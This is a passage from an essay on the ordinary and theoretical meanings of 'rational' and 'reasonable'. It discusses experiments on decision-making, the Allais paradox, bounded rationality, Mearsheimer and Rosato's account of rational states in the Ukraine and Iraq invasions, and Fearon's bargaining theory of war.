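| American soap operas | 36% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% | 38% | 43% | 72% |

Lawyers use phrases such as "reasonable doubt" and "rational basis", so the court figures partly reflect professional habit. The contrast is weaker in soap operas, where the difference between 36% and 23% could be chance. But the researchers found a similar contrast in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. English writers also tend to put "the" before a rational action and "a" before a reasonable one, as if there were one rational thing to do but several reasonable ones.

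The words "reasonable" and "rational" also affect what people expect and offer in economic games. In a Dictator Game, player A has $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous player B, who must accept it. Grossmann and colleagues put versions of this game to 1,741 people in three experiments, and on average participants expected reasonable people to share 7 to 20% more than rational people. In a later experiment, 1,116 people first recalled a time when somebody had acted either reasonably or rationally, then said what they would give themselves. The instructions for the two groups differed by a single word. Those who had recalled a reasonable act offered $4.28 on average, slightly more than the $3.96 offered by those who had recalled a rational one.

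The researchers conclude that people associate "rational" with maximising one's own preferences and "reasonable" with fairness and context. But maximising one's preferences doesn't require selfishness. A player who wants an equal split gets what she wants by giving away $5. People who expect a rational player to keep more apparently assume that she wants the money. So the everyday use of "rational" seems to include an assumption about goals, which instrumental rationality leaves out.

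People disagree about whether a rational person would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists say that a player who cares only about her own winnings should defect. Of 387 participants, 197 expected a rational person to defect and 190 expected cooperation. When asked about a reasonable person, 303 expected cooperation.

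Participants also distinguished "reasonable" from "kind". They thought it reasonable, but not kind, to defect against someone who had just taken advantage of one's cooperation. In games, negotiations and legal disputes, they tended to prefer a rational agent to represent them and a reasonable one to represent the other party.

Most of these participants were North Americans, so Grossmann and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in Urdu with about 600 people in Pakistan. They included bank employees in Islamabad, street merchants, and rural people who relied mostly on barter. The Pakistani participants also linked reasonable people with moral and social qualities, and expected them to give away more of 1,000 rupees than rational people would. The expected difference in giving was clear among the merchants and the barterers, but among the bank employees, who were the most educated group, it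 was small enough to be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that people learn the distinction from economics courses.

*Metajudgment*, a later review of research in several societies, concludes that laypeople's standards of good judgement are largely consistent across cultures, but that each person's standards vary with the situation. This variation fits people's preference for a rational lawyer to represent them and a reasonable one to represent the other side.

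### Judging a decision by its result

Luck also affects how people judge decisions. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments in which students evaluated decisions others had made under uncertainty. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate.

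In terms of length of life alone, the operation offered a 92% chance of five more years and an 8% chance of losing ten, an average gain of 4.6 − 0.8 = 3.8 years. That figure is the same whether the patient lives or dies. But the students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. After a good outcome, they also rated the decision maker as more competent and were more willing to let that person decide for them. For gambles with money, they thought less of a choice if the rejected gamble would have paid off.

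Psychologists call this outcome bias. The students knew that nothing relevant had been hidden from them, so they had no reason to treat a death as a sign that the surgeon had overlooked something, as people often sensibly do in ordinary life. When Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes should count in these evaluations, students said no, so they were breaking a rule they accepted. An army could better judge whether a lost attack was a bad decision by showing the plan to officers who haven't heard what happened.

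### Asking the agent

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler propose that agents should judge their own rationality. Under their test, which Gilboa (2010) states in *Questions in Decision Theory*, a mode of behaviour is rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. The analysis can't include new facts, so a woman who regrets a bet only because she lost may still have been rational. But if she regrets her cyclic preferences once a theorist points them out, those preferences were irrational for her.

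Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, states the test in terms of embarrassment, a word he took from the psychologist Amos Tversky, and adds that the agent must have been able to do the analysis at the time. People often choose differently when the same options are described in different words, which is called a framing effect. Gilboa has seen many classes of students do this, and none of them tried to defend it. Nobody plays perfect chess, although logic determines what perfect play would be, but most people aren't embarrassed by that because no person or computer can work out the answer. Gilboa therefore thinks that framing effects are probably irrational for most people, but that imperfect chess isn't.

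If people want to change their choices once they understand a theory, it makes sense to teach them the theory. If they don't, economists should revise the theory to fit what people do instead of urging people to follow it. Under this test, experiments determine which axioms are requirements of rationality, and the answer may vary with education and culture.

The test can also apply to goals. Suppose a friend tells the vain commander that he is about to sacrifice a battalion to show up a rival. The plan was irrational for him if he is ashamed and calls off the attack, but not if he cheerfully agrees with the description. The friend should speak before the battle, because after a defeat the commander will wish he had stayed in camp, and he may not be able to tell whether the argument or the casualties changed his mind. Experimenters can avoid this problem by confronting people with their choices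 between lotteries before anyone draws the winning numbers.

### Savage's error

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to make some hypothetical choices. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. He must choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
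|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. The sure-thing principle implies that these tickets shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C.

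Savage himself first chose A and D. After thinking about the tickets, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error in the original choices. He thought a person can reasonably give something up for certainty, which only A offers.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. To compare how persuasive the two sides were, they then gave those who broke the sure-thing principle an argument for following it, and those who followed it Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

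The earlier test had only 29 participants and used imaginary money, which people may treat carelessly. Two experimenters in Germany later repeated it with 147 people and real payments, which averaged about €13 for the whole session.

| First choices | Argument they then read | People | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 |
| Followed the principle | Allais's | 87 | 33 |

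So 60 people broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did so afterwards. At first, about half of them chose as Allais recommended, and the rest made the opposite pair of choices, the equivalent of B and C. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 chose as Allais recommended. Nobody had offered an argument for the opposite pair, and most people who had chosen it gave it up.

### Choosing the rule first

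Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about six axioms before giving them any lotteries, and used coloured circles to explain them. The axioms included transitivity, independence and a rule against choosing a lottery when another gives a better chance of every larger prize. Participants who selected an axiom agreed to have it applied to their choices. For example, a participant who selected transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C if the experimenters based her payment on that rule.

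Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A after someone has chosen A over B and B over C. Participants selected these reversed rules about 10% of the time. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six axioms, and 39% selected all six and none of the reversed rules.

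The participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or change nothing. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

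By Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, choices were irrational for the people who revised them to fit the axioms. People who gave up the axiom instead had been wrong about which rule they wanted. The conflicts people left alone are harder to classify. These people still said they wanted to follow a rule after seeing that their choice broke it, which looks incoherent. But they didn't wish to change anything, so their choices weren't irrational by this test. Perhaps some liked the rule in general but not in that case, and others didn't care enough about a few dollars to think it through.

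### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Slovic and Tversky's result, which seems to favour Allais, conflicts less than it appears to with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, which seems to favour Savage. In the German experiment, 32 of the 60 people who broke the sure-thing principle (53%) switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised their choices to fit an axiom in slightly fewer conflicts, 47%. The total number of people breaking the principle in Germany didn't fall, because others started breaking it after reading Allais's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't give anyone a reason to break an axiom, so they couldn't observe a comparable shift.

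Their 47% is also an average over six axioms, some of which few people would defend breaking, such as the one against taking a lottery that is worse at every level of prize. For the sure-thing principle alone, 83% of participants wanted to follow it, and 75% of these then broke it. Of those who broke it, only 34% changed their lottery choices, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither.

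The way experimenters explain the axioms may matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that introduce axioms in abstract terms from those that confront participants directly. "Ignore whatever two options have in common" sounds sensible when the options are coloured circles. It may sound less sensible to someone who sees that following it means giving up a guaranteed prize. Seeing this consequence helps her understand the principle better in one way, but the prize may also distract her from a good argument.

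Some people would probably have switched without reading anything, since people often answer the same lottery question differently on different occasions. But random switching wouldn't explain why so many people in Germany ended up with the pair of choices that Allais defended. The arguments persuaded people in both directions. So the sure-thing principle appears to be a requirement of rationality for some people and not for others, which Gilboa's account allows. A person who would accept whichever argument she heard hasn't yet shown which group she belongs to. A fair test would give her both arguments before asking her to choose again.

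### Stubborn, slow and docile agents

Gilboa raises an objection to his own test. In his example, a woman and a man make the choices that Allais described, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to them. The woman understands it and wants to change her choices, but the man doesn't follow. The test implies that she was irrational and he was rational.

Gilboa accepts this result, but replies that rationality is a term that helps theorists and decision makers talk to each other, "not a medal of honor" for clever people. If the man can't learn the axiom, he will keep behaving the same way, and economists should plan for that.

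This is a good reason to want a word for behaviour that argument won't change, but "rational" is a strange choice. The deluded graduate student who is certain of his own brilliance isn't embarrassed when people analyse his beliefs, and he doesn't want to change them, so he seems to pass the test more easily than a sensible person with an open mind.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A choice is subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong, and objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right. The deluded student's choice is only subjectively rational. In the paper's model, an agent has a set of probabilities that fit the evidence, and a choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's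 under every probability in the set. A commander whose evidence puts his chance of victory between 0.62 and 0.8 can convince his officers to attack, because even at 0.62 the attack is worth +0.5. With the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.8, he can't convince them either to attack or to stay. The distinction is useful, but it makes the verdict depend on the audience. The student could convince his admirers, so somebody has to decide whose agreement counts.

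Drawing on work by Allais's followers in the 1970s, Mongin (2019) proposes that experimenters collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and use these to identify which participants are rational. Those participants' endorsement of a rule would then count in its favour. The method risks circularity, because an experimenter who already thinks that rational people obey the independence axiom might select participants for their skill in defending it.

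*Rational choice*, a philosophical paper that starts from Gilboa's idea, asks whether a good argument against an agent's choices exists, instead of whether the agent accepts it. Suppose a guest at a party would choose exactly one glass of wine if someone offered her every possible amount at once, but takes one more glass whenever someone offers it. The host will offer one glass and, if she accepts, another. She ends up with either no wine or two glasses, and she wanted neither. Nobody deceived her and nothing stopped her from having one glass, so her choices are at fault by her own standards, whether or not she can follow the argument against them.

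The paper defines choices as rational if, in every possible sequence of decisions, they lead only to outcomes that the agent would have accepted from the full range available at the start. Write *T* for a sequence of decisions, *T*\* for all the outcomes it could lead to, *C*(*T*\*) for those the agent would accept if offered all of them at once, and *C*\*(*T*) for those her choices could actually bring about. The definition requires that

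*C*\*(*T*) ⊆ *C*(*T*\*) for every *T*.

The guest breaks this rule, because *C*(*T*\*) contains only one glass, while *C*\*(*T*) contains no glasses or two.

This version of the test deals with slow-witted agents who defeat their own purposes, since they can no longer pass by failing to understand. But it is weaker than most theorists expect. Someone might accept a mild electric shock for $2, and a second for another $2, but prefer no money and no shocks to $4 and both shocks. Her preferences form a cycle. She can still pass if she would be content with any of the three results when offered all of them together, because a theorist who objects to the cycle can't point to an outcome she would have refused. The deluded student can pass too, since his fault is in his beliefs about himself and the test doesn't address bad beliefs.

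Limited evidence suggests that less reflective people may change their choices more readily. In an online experiment on the independence axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants with lower scores were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, though Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive. These participants may have made more careless mistakes and been glad to correct them. They may also have deferred to whatever looked like the official answer. If so, a deferential person could fail Gilboa's test even though their original choice was sound.

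### When thinking costs more than it gains

A better defence of the man who couldn't follow the axiom is that he may have chosen as well as anyone could with his time and abilities. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, argued in the 1950s that people can't compare every option and often take the first one that is good enough. He called this "satisficing", and it is what Grossmann's participants expected of a reasonable person. In 1976 Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so a hurried doctor who misses the best treatment can still be procedurally rational.

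Simon's account leaves open how much deliberation is appropriate. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out an approach called resource-rational analysis in 2020, treat this as a problem of its own. An agent has several ways of reaching a decision, and the best is the one for which

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the time and effort spent

is highest.

Suppose the commander's evidence gives him a 0.7 chance of victory, so attacking at once has an expected utility of +2.5. He could instead spend two hours rereading the scouts' reports. He thinks there is an 80% chance that his estimate would then rise to 0.75 and a 20% chance that it would fall to 0.5, in which case he would stay in camp. But the enemy would dig in while he reads, which would lower his chance of victory by 0.04 whatever he concludes.

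| Policy | If the reports prove encouraging (80%) | If they prove discouraging (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | +3.75 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Reread, if the enemy did nothing | +3.75 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Reread while the enemy digs in | +2.75 | 0 | +2.2 |

Rereading would be worth 0.5 if it caused no delay. With the delay, it leaves him 0.3 worse off than attacking at once. If he attacks, there is a one-in-five chance that another reading would have stopped him. In that case, a critic can show him afterwards what he missed, using only the same reports. He can admit the mistake and still not wish he had taken the two hours. If the delay lowered his chance of victory by less than 0.025, rereading would be the better policy, and he would not have this excuse.

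This calculation also takes time, and the commander could ask whether that time is well spent too, so he has to stop somewhere. In practice he will follow a habit, such as rereading reports unless the enemy is digging in. A critic can ask whether that habit serves commanders well across many battles, but it would be unfair to demand that the commander prove its worth during a battle.

A more serious difficulty is that an observer can excuse almost any choice by supposing that a better one would have taken too much time or effort to work out, just as an observer can remove every cycle in an agent's preferences by redescribing the options. To avoid this, researchers need evidence about the time and effort required that doesn't come from the behaviour they want to excuse. For example, they can give people more time or a larger reward for accuracy and see whether the mistake becomes rarer. If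 it doesn't, lack of time or effort probably wasn't the cause.

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim argues that human limits also restrict how much coherence anyone can demand. He describes an experiment in which students considered two jobs, A paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and B paying $36,500 with 5 days. When the students had to choose, most chose B. When they had to say what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as job A, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A. Many psychologists infer that people often have no settled preference until they are asked, and construct one in response.

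If so, Kim thinks, it makes no sense to require that a person's preferences be coherent across every decision she might face, because she would have to consider every possible state of the world in full detail, and nobody can. He compares the requirement to asking people to rank dog alarms they can't hear and then insisting that their rankings be transitive. He would require coherence within a particular decision and treat wider coherence as a matter of degree.

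This argument is convincing about preferences over every possible life, but it doesn't excuse the students. They could easily understand both questions about the jobs, and a student who compared her two answers would see the conflict in a minute. Someone choosing a real job would have good reason to compare them. Limited resources excuse an agent only from thinking that is beyond her or takes more effort than it is worth. That may excuse the man who couldn't follow the axiom, but not a man who could follow it and had time to listen but refused.

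### What usage can settle

Studies of how people use "rational" can show that a theorist is wrong to claim the word's ordinary meaning. An economist who tells a newspaper that sharing money in a Dictator Game is irrational should expect some readers to hear a recommendation to be selfish, because many people expect rational players to keep more. Anyone who uses "rational" to mean only choosing suitable means needs to say so. Grossmann and colleagues also argue that people who depart from game theorists' predictions may understand the game and be trying to be reasonable. A researcher who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether they were doing that or had misunderstood the game.

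But these studies offer little evidence about Broome's claim that only incoherence is irrational. Grossmann and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a woman who plans her week around her horoscope is irrational if her beliefs are consistent. They also asked mostly about "rational" people, and someone can fall short of that description without being irrational. People expect a rational person to search every alternative, but few would call a shopper irrational for buying the first decent coat she sees. To learn when people call someone irrational, researchers would have to describe agents who each have only one fault, such as an unsupported belief or a pointless goal, and ask whether each agent is irrational.

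Even a complete survey wouldn't show which standard people ought to use. Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions by their results, so a definition of "good decision" based only on those ratings would include luck. But the students also said that results shouldn't count. Their considered opinion is better evidence of the standard they accept than their ratings are, for the same reason that Savage's second answer to Allais was better evidence than his first. People can still be wrong about which standard to accept, even after thinking carefully.

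## Historical cases of leaders called irrational

Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, British Prime Minister Boris Johnson said President Vladimir Putin might be thinking illogically and failing to see the disaster ahead. After the invasion, American senator Mitt Romney said it proved that Putin could make self-defeating decisions. Other critics called Putin irrational because he had started an unjust war of conquest.

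In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that leaders who fail or act wickedly are not necessarily irrational. *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), an edited extract from the book published in UnHerd, explains that careful leaders can fail because of events they could not foresee or control, and that leaders can plan a murderous policy carefully. Anyone who judges Putin's rationality by how the war went is repeating the error of Baron and Hershey's students, who thought worse of a physician's decision if the patient died. Mearsheimer and Rosato look at how leaders reach their decisions, and conclude that most states are rational most of the time.

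### A credible theory and an open debate

For Mearsheimer and Rosato, a rational policy must rest on a credible theory of how international politics works and come from a deliberative process. A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its account of causes is logical, and substantial evidence supports it. In a deliberative process, the main decision makers debate vigorously and without inhibition, and then someone makes the final choice.

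*What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck 2023) describes three forms that this process can take. Officials may argue until they agree, fail to agree and leave the decision to the leader, or share a theory and a preferred policy from the start. They spoil the process if they silence or coerce one another, lie, or withhold information.

Aaron MacLean's *Realism meets reality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) reviews the theories that Mearsheimer and Rosato accept. Both are realists, but they accept theories from three academic schools. Realists think that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them from one another. Liberals think that democracy, trade and international institutions make war less likely, and constructivists emphasise the influence of ideas. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject racial theories and the domino theory, which predicts that a change of regime in one country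 will spread to its neighbours. Leaders who rely on analogies or rules of thumb instead of a theory also fail the first condition.

These conditions let leaders pursue almost any goal, however immoral, as long as they put their state's survival first, because a state that no longer exists can't pursue anything else. But this reason makes survival valuable as a means, and people can sometimes get what they want by dissolving their state. East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, and it would be odd to call that vote irrational.

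Mearsheimer and Rosato find only one state, Nazi Germany, that failed to put survival first, since it kept fighting when defeat was certain. MacLean doesn't find this puzzling, because Hitler's regime existed to dominate other peoples and saw no value in surviving once it could no longer do so. MacLean argues that a regime and the state it governs can have different goals, so it matters whose survival comes first.

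Two more reviews of the book, Insight Turkey's *How States Think* and the University of Navarra's *States are (almost) always rational in international politics* (2024), list its main cases. Mearsheimer and Rosato chose the ten cases in the top row because other scholars often call them irrational.

| Verdict | Long-term strategies | Decisions in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Germany's before the First World War; Japan's and France's before the Second; America's pursuit of a liberal world order after the Cold War; NATO's expansion | Germany's decision for war in 1914; its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941; Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941; America's settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 |
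| Not rational | Germany's plan before 1914 to build a bigger navy than Britain's; Britain's decision in the 1930s not to maintain an army fit for a continental war | America's Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961; its invasion of Iraq in 2003 |

### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

In the book's preface, Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that Putin had a credible theory behind the war in Ukraine, and they cite the speech in which he explained his decision to invade. He said that NATO's eastward expansion was making Russia's situation more dangerous every year and threatened the existence of the state. This is balance-of-power reasoning, a standard part of realism, in which a state tries to stop its rivals from gaining too great an advantage. In December 2021 Russia had proposed that Ukraine become neutral and that NATO forces in Eastern Europe withdraw to their 1997 positions, but the United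 States refused. On this account, Putin went to war to prevent a shift in power after diplomacy had failed to do so.

The claim that Putin's speech and Russia's proposal reveal his main motive is an inference. Gluck points out that Putin had also publicly expressed deep convictions about Ukrainian identity, which may have motivated him too. In a well-known essay, Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people, although Mearsheimer and Rosato note that he also wrote there that Ukraine's future was up to its citizens.

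Whether Putin's invasion of Ukraine counts as rational depends partly on his motive. In GLG's interview *John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato Discuss "How States Think"*, Mearsheimer says that invading to absorb Ukraine into a greater Russia would have been irrational, but that invading to keep it out of NATO was not. Since he allows states almost any goal, he presumably means that no credible theory recommends such a conquest. Either way, Mearsheimer has to know what Putin wanted before he can judge the decision, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the invasion alone can't show this.

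Putin also seems to have expected a quick victory. American officials did too, and thought Russia could take Kyiv within days, so his estimate may have been reasonable at the time even though it turned out badly wrong. But those officials were judging by their own evidence. Someone in Moscow may have known more about the condition of the Russian army and either not told Putin or been ignored.

There is less evidence about deliberation. Mearsheimer and Rosato quote a 2008 memorandum by William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow. Burns had talked to hardliners and to Putin's sharpest liberal critics, and reported that they all saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as a direct challenge to Russian interests. Mearsheimer and Rosato also quote the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who said that Russia's decision-making mechanism "was fully employed". They accept that Putin relied on a few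 like-minded confidants for the final decision, but say that this is not unusual in a crisis.

Burns's memorandum is good evidence that Russia's elite opposed Ukraine joining NATO, but he wrote it fourteen years before the invasion, so it isn't evidence that anyone debated whether to invade. Lavrov had an obvious interest in making the process sound normal. Gluck adds that many senior officials knew nothing of the plans in the weeks before the invasion. He also quotes James Cleverly, a British minister, who said that people had failed to tell Putin what he needed to hear and that Putin had not listened to those who did.

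*Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2023) is a debate in *Foreign Affairs* about Mearsheimer and Rosato's book. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders think, describes a meeting of Russia's Security Council that the state televised three days before invading Ukraine. Every member agreed with Putin, and she regards the meeting as a show. Mearsheimer and Rosato's definition of rationality allows them to answer that the members shared Putin's theory from the start, but frightened officials would have said the same things. Yarhi-Milo also claims that dissenting ministers and officers lost their posts, went into exile or disappeared. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that no minister or top general was fired. If they are right, she was wrong about the dismissals, but officials can keep their posts by staying quiet.

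In *John Mearsheimer* (Lieven and Mearsheimer, 2024), a public conversation, Mearsheimer says there is a bit of evidence that Putin consulted others, but concedes that there isn't a lot. The second condition of his definition is therefore unproven for Russia, so he can claim at most that the invasion of Ukraine may have been rational.

### The American decision to invade Iraq

Mearsheimer and Rosato think that President George W. Bush's administration failed both conditions in 2003. It relied on the domino theory and on the theory that a country can impose democracy on another by force, both of which they say scholars had discredited before the war. They also say that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down debate by refusing to discuss seriously what would happen in Iraq and the surrounding countries after Baghdad fell, and by pressuring the intelligence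 agencies to support their views.

Yarhi-Milo disputes both findings. She thinks the administration had a clear theory, that Iraq would get nuclear weapons unless the United States attacked first. She also notes that Rumsfeld and the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, debated whether to invade and how large a force to send. But officials can debate the size of an invasion force and still refuse to discuss the occupation, so her evidence doesn't rule out the obstruction that Mearsheimer and Rosato describe. As for the theory, members of the administration spoke of both weapons and democracy, and historians have to infer which mattered more.

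Roberts (2023), a historian reviewing the book, agrees that supporters of the war shut down discussion, and blames this for the lack of planning for the occupation. But he adds that such tactics are normal when officials disagree, and quite rational for people who strongly believe in their cause. An official who silences his opponents may be choosing an effective way to reach his own goal while making the government's decision worse. In that case, the charge of irrationality applies to the government but not necessarily to him.

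Iraq had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme of the kind that Bush's advisers feared. According to Yarhi-Milo, later inquiries found that the advisers had not considered every explanation for Saddam Hussein's refusal to let inspectors verify this. The political scientist Robert Jervis noted that intelligence analysts did try to see the world as Saddam saw it, and so believed that he had great incentives to acquire such weapons. That was a sensible way to start, but if the analysts and advisers then treated one plausible explanation as the only one, they were at fault in how they formed their beliefs. They would have been equally at fault if everyone had debated freely, or if the weapons had existed.

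Yarhi-Milo thinks it defies common sense to call the Russian decision rational and the American one irrational because of how each government deliberated. Mearsheimer and Rosato can reply that they have evidence of obstruction in Washington but not in Moscow. But journalists and official investigators questioned many of the Americans involved, and nobody has been able to question Putin's confidants in the same way. The lack of evidence of obstruction in Moscow is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

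### Objections to the two conditions

Mearsheimer opposed NATO's expansion and predicted that it would cause trouble. He still calls the expansion rational because three respected liberal theories supported it. The Navarra review objects that, by this standard, not invading Ukraine would have been as rational for Putin as invading. MacLean suspects circular reasoning: international relations theorists need leaders to be rational, and they reach that conclusion by counting their own theories as the rational ones.

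Rosato answers that people tend to call anyone who rejects their favourite theory irrational, even though several theories have substantial evidence behind them. This is a fair reply to the complaint about NATO, since two doctors can recommend different treatments without either being irrational. It helps Mearsheimer and Rosato's larger project less, because they also argue that nobody could understand or predict states if most of them were irrational. If a rational state may either invade or not, an opponent who knows only that it is rational can't tell which to expect.

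Insight Turkey's reviewer doubts that leaders outside the West know these academic theories, and points out that a theory of how states behave isn't advice about how they should. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that the idea of a credible theory has conceptual problems and that the book's conclusions go beyond its evidence. Mearsheimer and Rosato answered critics of both the concept and the evidence in *Homo Theoreticus* (2024). The title is their name for human beings, who they think can't make sense of the world without theories.

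A leader can also apply a good theory badly. The Navarra reviewer argues that a respectable theory may recommend a policy that the evidence shows is bound to fail in the circumstances. The commander who dismissed his scouts could have had an excellent theory of how armies take hills. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that leaders face great uncertainty and often have poor information, which excuses many mistaken estimates. Uncertainty doesn't excuse a leader who ignores the information he has. Open debate might expose his mistake, but not if everybody in the room shares it, and Mearsheimer and Rosato's definition counts unanimous agreement as deliberation.

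They could close this gap by requiring leaders to base estimates of their chances on the evidence. But they reject expected utility as a standard for foreign policy because they think nobody can determine such probabilities. Gluck finds this unconvincing. It makes more sense for the United States to prepare for a terrorist attack than for a British landing in Massachusetts because the attack is more likely. A leader who chooses war over waiting must also have some opinion about which is likely to turn out better, even if he can't put a number on it.

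Other critics doubt that debate makes decisions more rational. Yarhi-Milo cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which people made foreign policy decisions alone or in groups. The groups were as biased as their members. Mearsheimer and Rosato object that people answering survey questions for a small reward take less care than leaders deciding matters of life and death. Yarhi-Milo answers with a study of 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, who judged the credibility of the same signals differently depending on their views about foreign policy. They were experienced politicians, but their choices were still hypothetical.

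Roberts raises the case of Stalin, who at the height of his power listened to briefings and then deliberated mainly alone. Leonid Brezhnev, a later Soviet leader, held real discussions with his colleagues. Roberts doubts that this difference alone makes Stalin's foreign policy less rational. Debate is a good way for a government to find its mistakes, but a solitary ruler who looks hard for evidence against his own plans may find his too.

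The dispute about ideology and emotion is sharpest over Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer and Rosato quote Hitler and his generals reasoning about power and strategy, and they call racist motives secondary. MacLean complains that they quote nobody thinking in racist terms. Roberts accepts that strategy may have prompted the attack, but says Hitler's ideology led him to answer the Soviet threat with war and shaped the exterminatory way Germany fought it. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply to critics of this kind that emotions rarely drive such decisions, and that in their ten cases they found no leader overwhelmed by emotion.

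Strong feelings don't make a decision irrational, since a frightened leader may be right to be afraid. Ideology is a bigger problem for Mearsheimer and Rosato, because they list racial theories as not credible. If a racial theory persuaded Hitler to invade, the invasion fails their first condition. Their verdict therefore depends on which of his reasons mattered most, and a few quotations about strategy aren't enough to show which did.

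### Why rational leaders might fight a costly war

Some people think that any war that ruins both sides must have been irrational for at least one of them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, takes this view seriously. Both sides would have been better off reaching the same final settlement without fighting, so he asks why they didn't agree to it beforehand. Showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost doesn't answer this question, because a peaceful division might have suited both even better.

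Suppose that countries A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, and that war would cost each of them 10. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. In general, if they agree that A's chance is *p*, A will accept any share above 100*p* − 10, and B will let A have any share below 100*p* + 10. The gap between these figures is always 20, the combined cost of the war. This assumes that the countries can divide the prize or compensate each other in some other way, and that neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake.

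Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5.

| | Chance that A wins | What war is worth to each side, by its own estimate | Terms it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's view | 0.8 | 80 − 10 = 70 | At least 70 for A |
| B's view | 0.5 | 50 − 10 = 40 | At most 60 for A |

A and B together want at least 110, but there is only 100 to share, so each prefers war to anything the other would offer. With these costs, a settlement is possible only if the two estimates differ by less than 0.2.

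But Fearon doesn't think disagreement is a full explanation. On a strict view of rationality, two people with the same information should give an event the same probability. If A and B have read the same reports and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake, perhaps because the problem was too complicated or because national pride affected its judgement. Fearon counts mistakes caused by complexity as bounded rationality. This strict view of rationality will seem too demanding to readers who agree with Gilboa and his colleagues that loose evidence may not support any precise probability.

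Perhaps A has a secret weapon that justifies its 0.8, and B's 0.5 is reasonable given what B knows. Even then, B should wonder why A is turning down 60. If A could prove that it had the weapon, both would put A's chance of winning at 0.8, and both would prefer any split that gave A between 70 and 90 to war. So Fearon also has to explain why A doesn't prove it. A can't just announce the weapon, because a country without one would say the same thing to get a better deal. If A reveals how the weapon works, B may find a defence against it.

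Fearon finds both problems in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian army than Russia had about Japan's. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. Similarly, in July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

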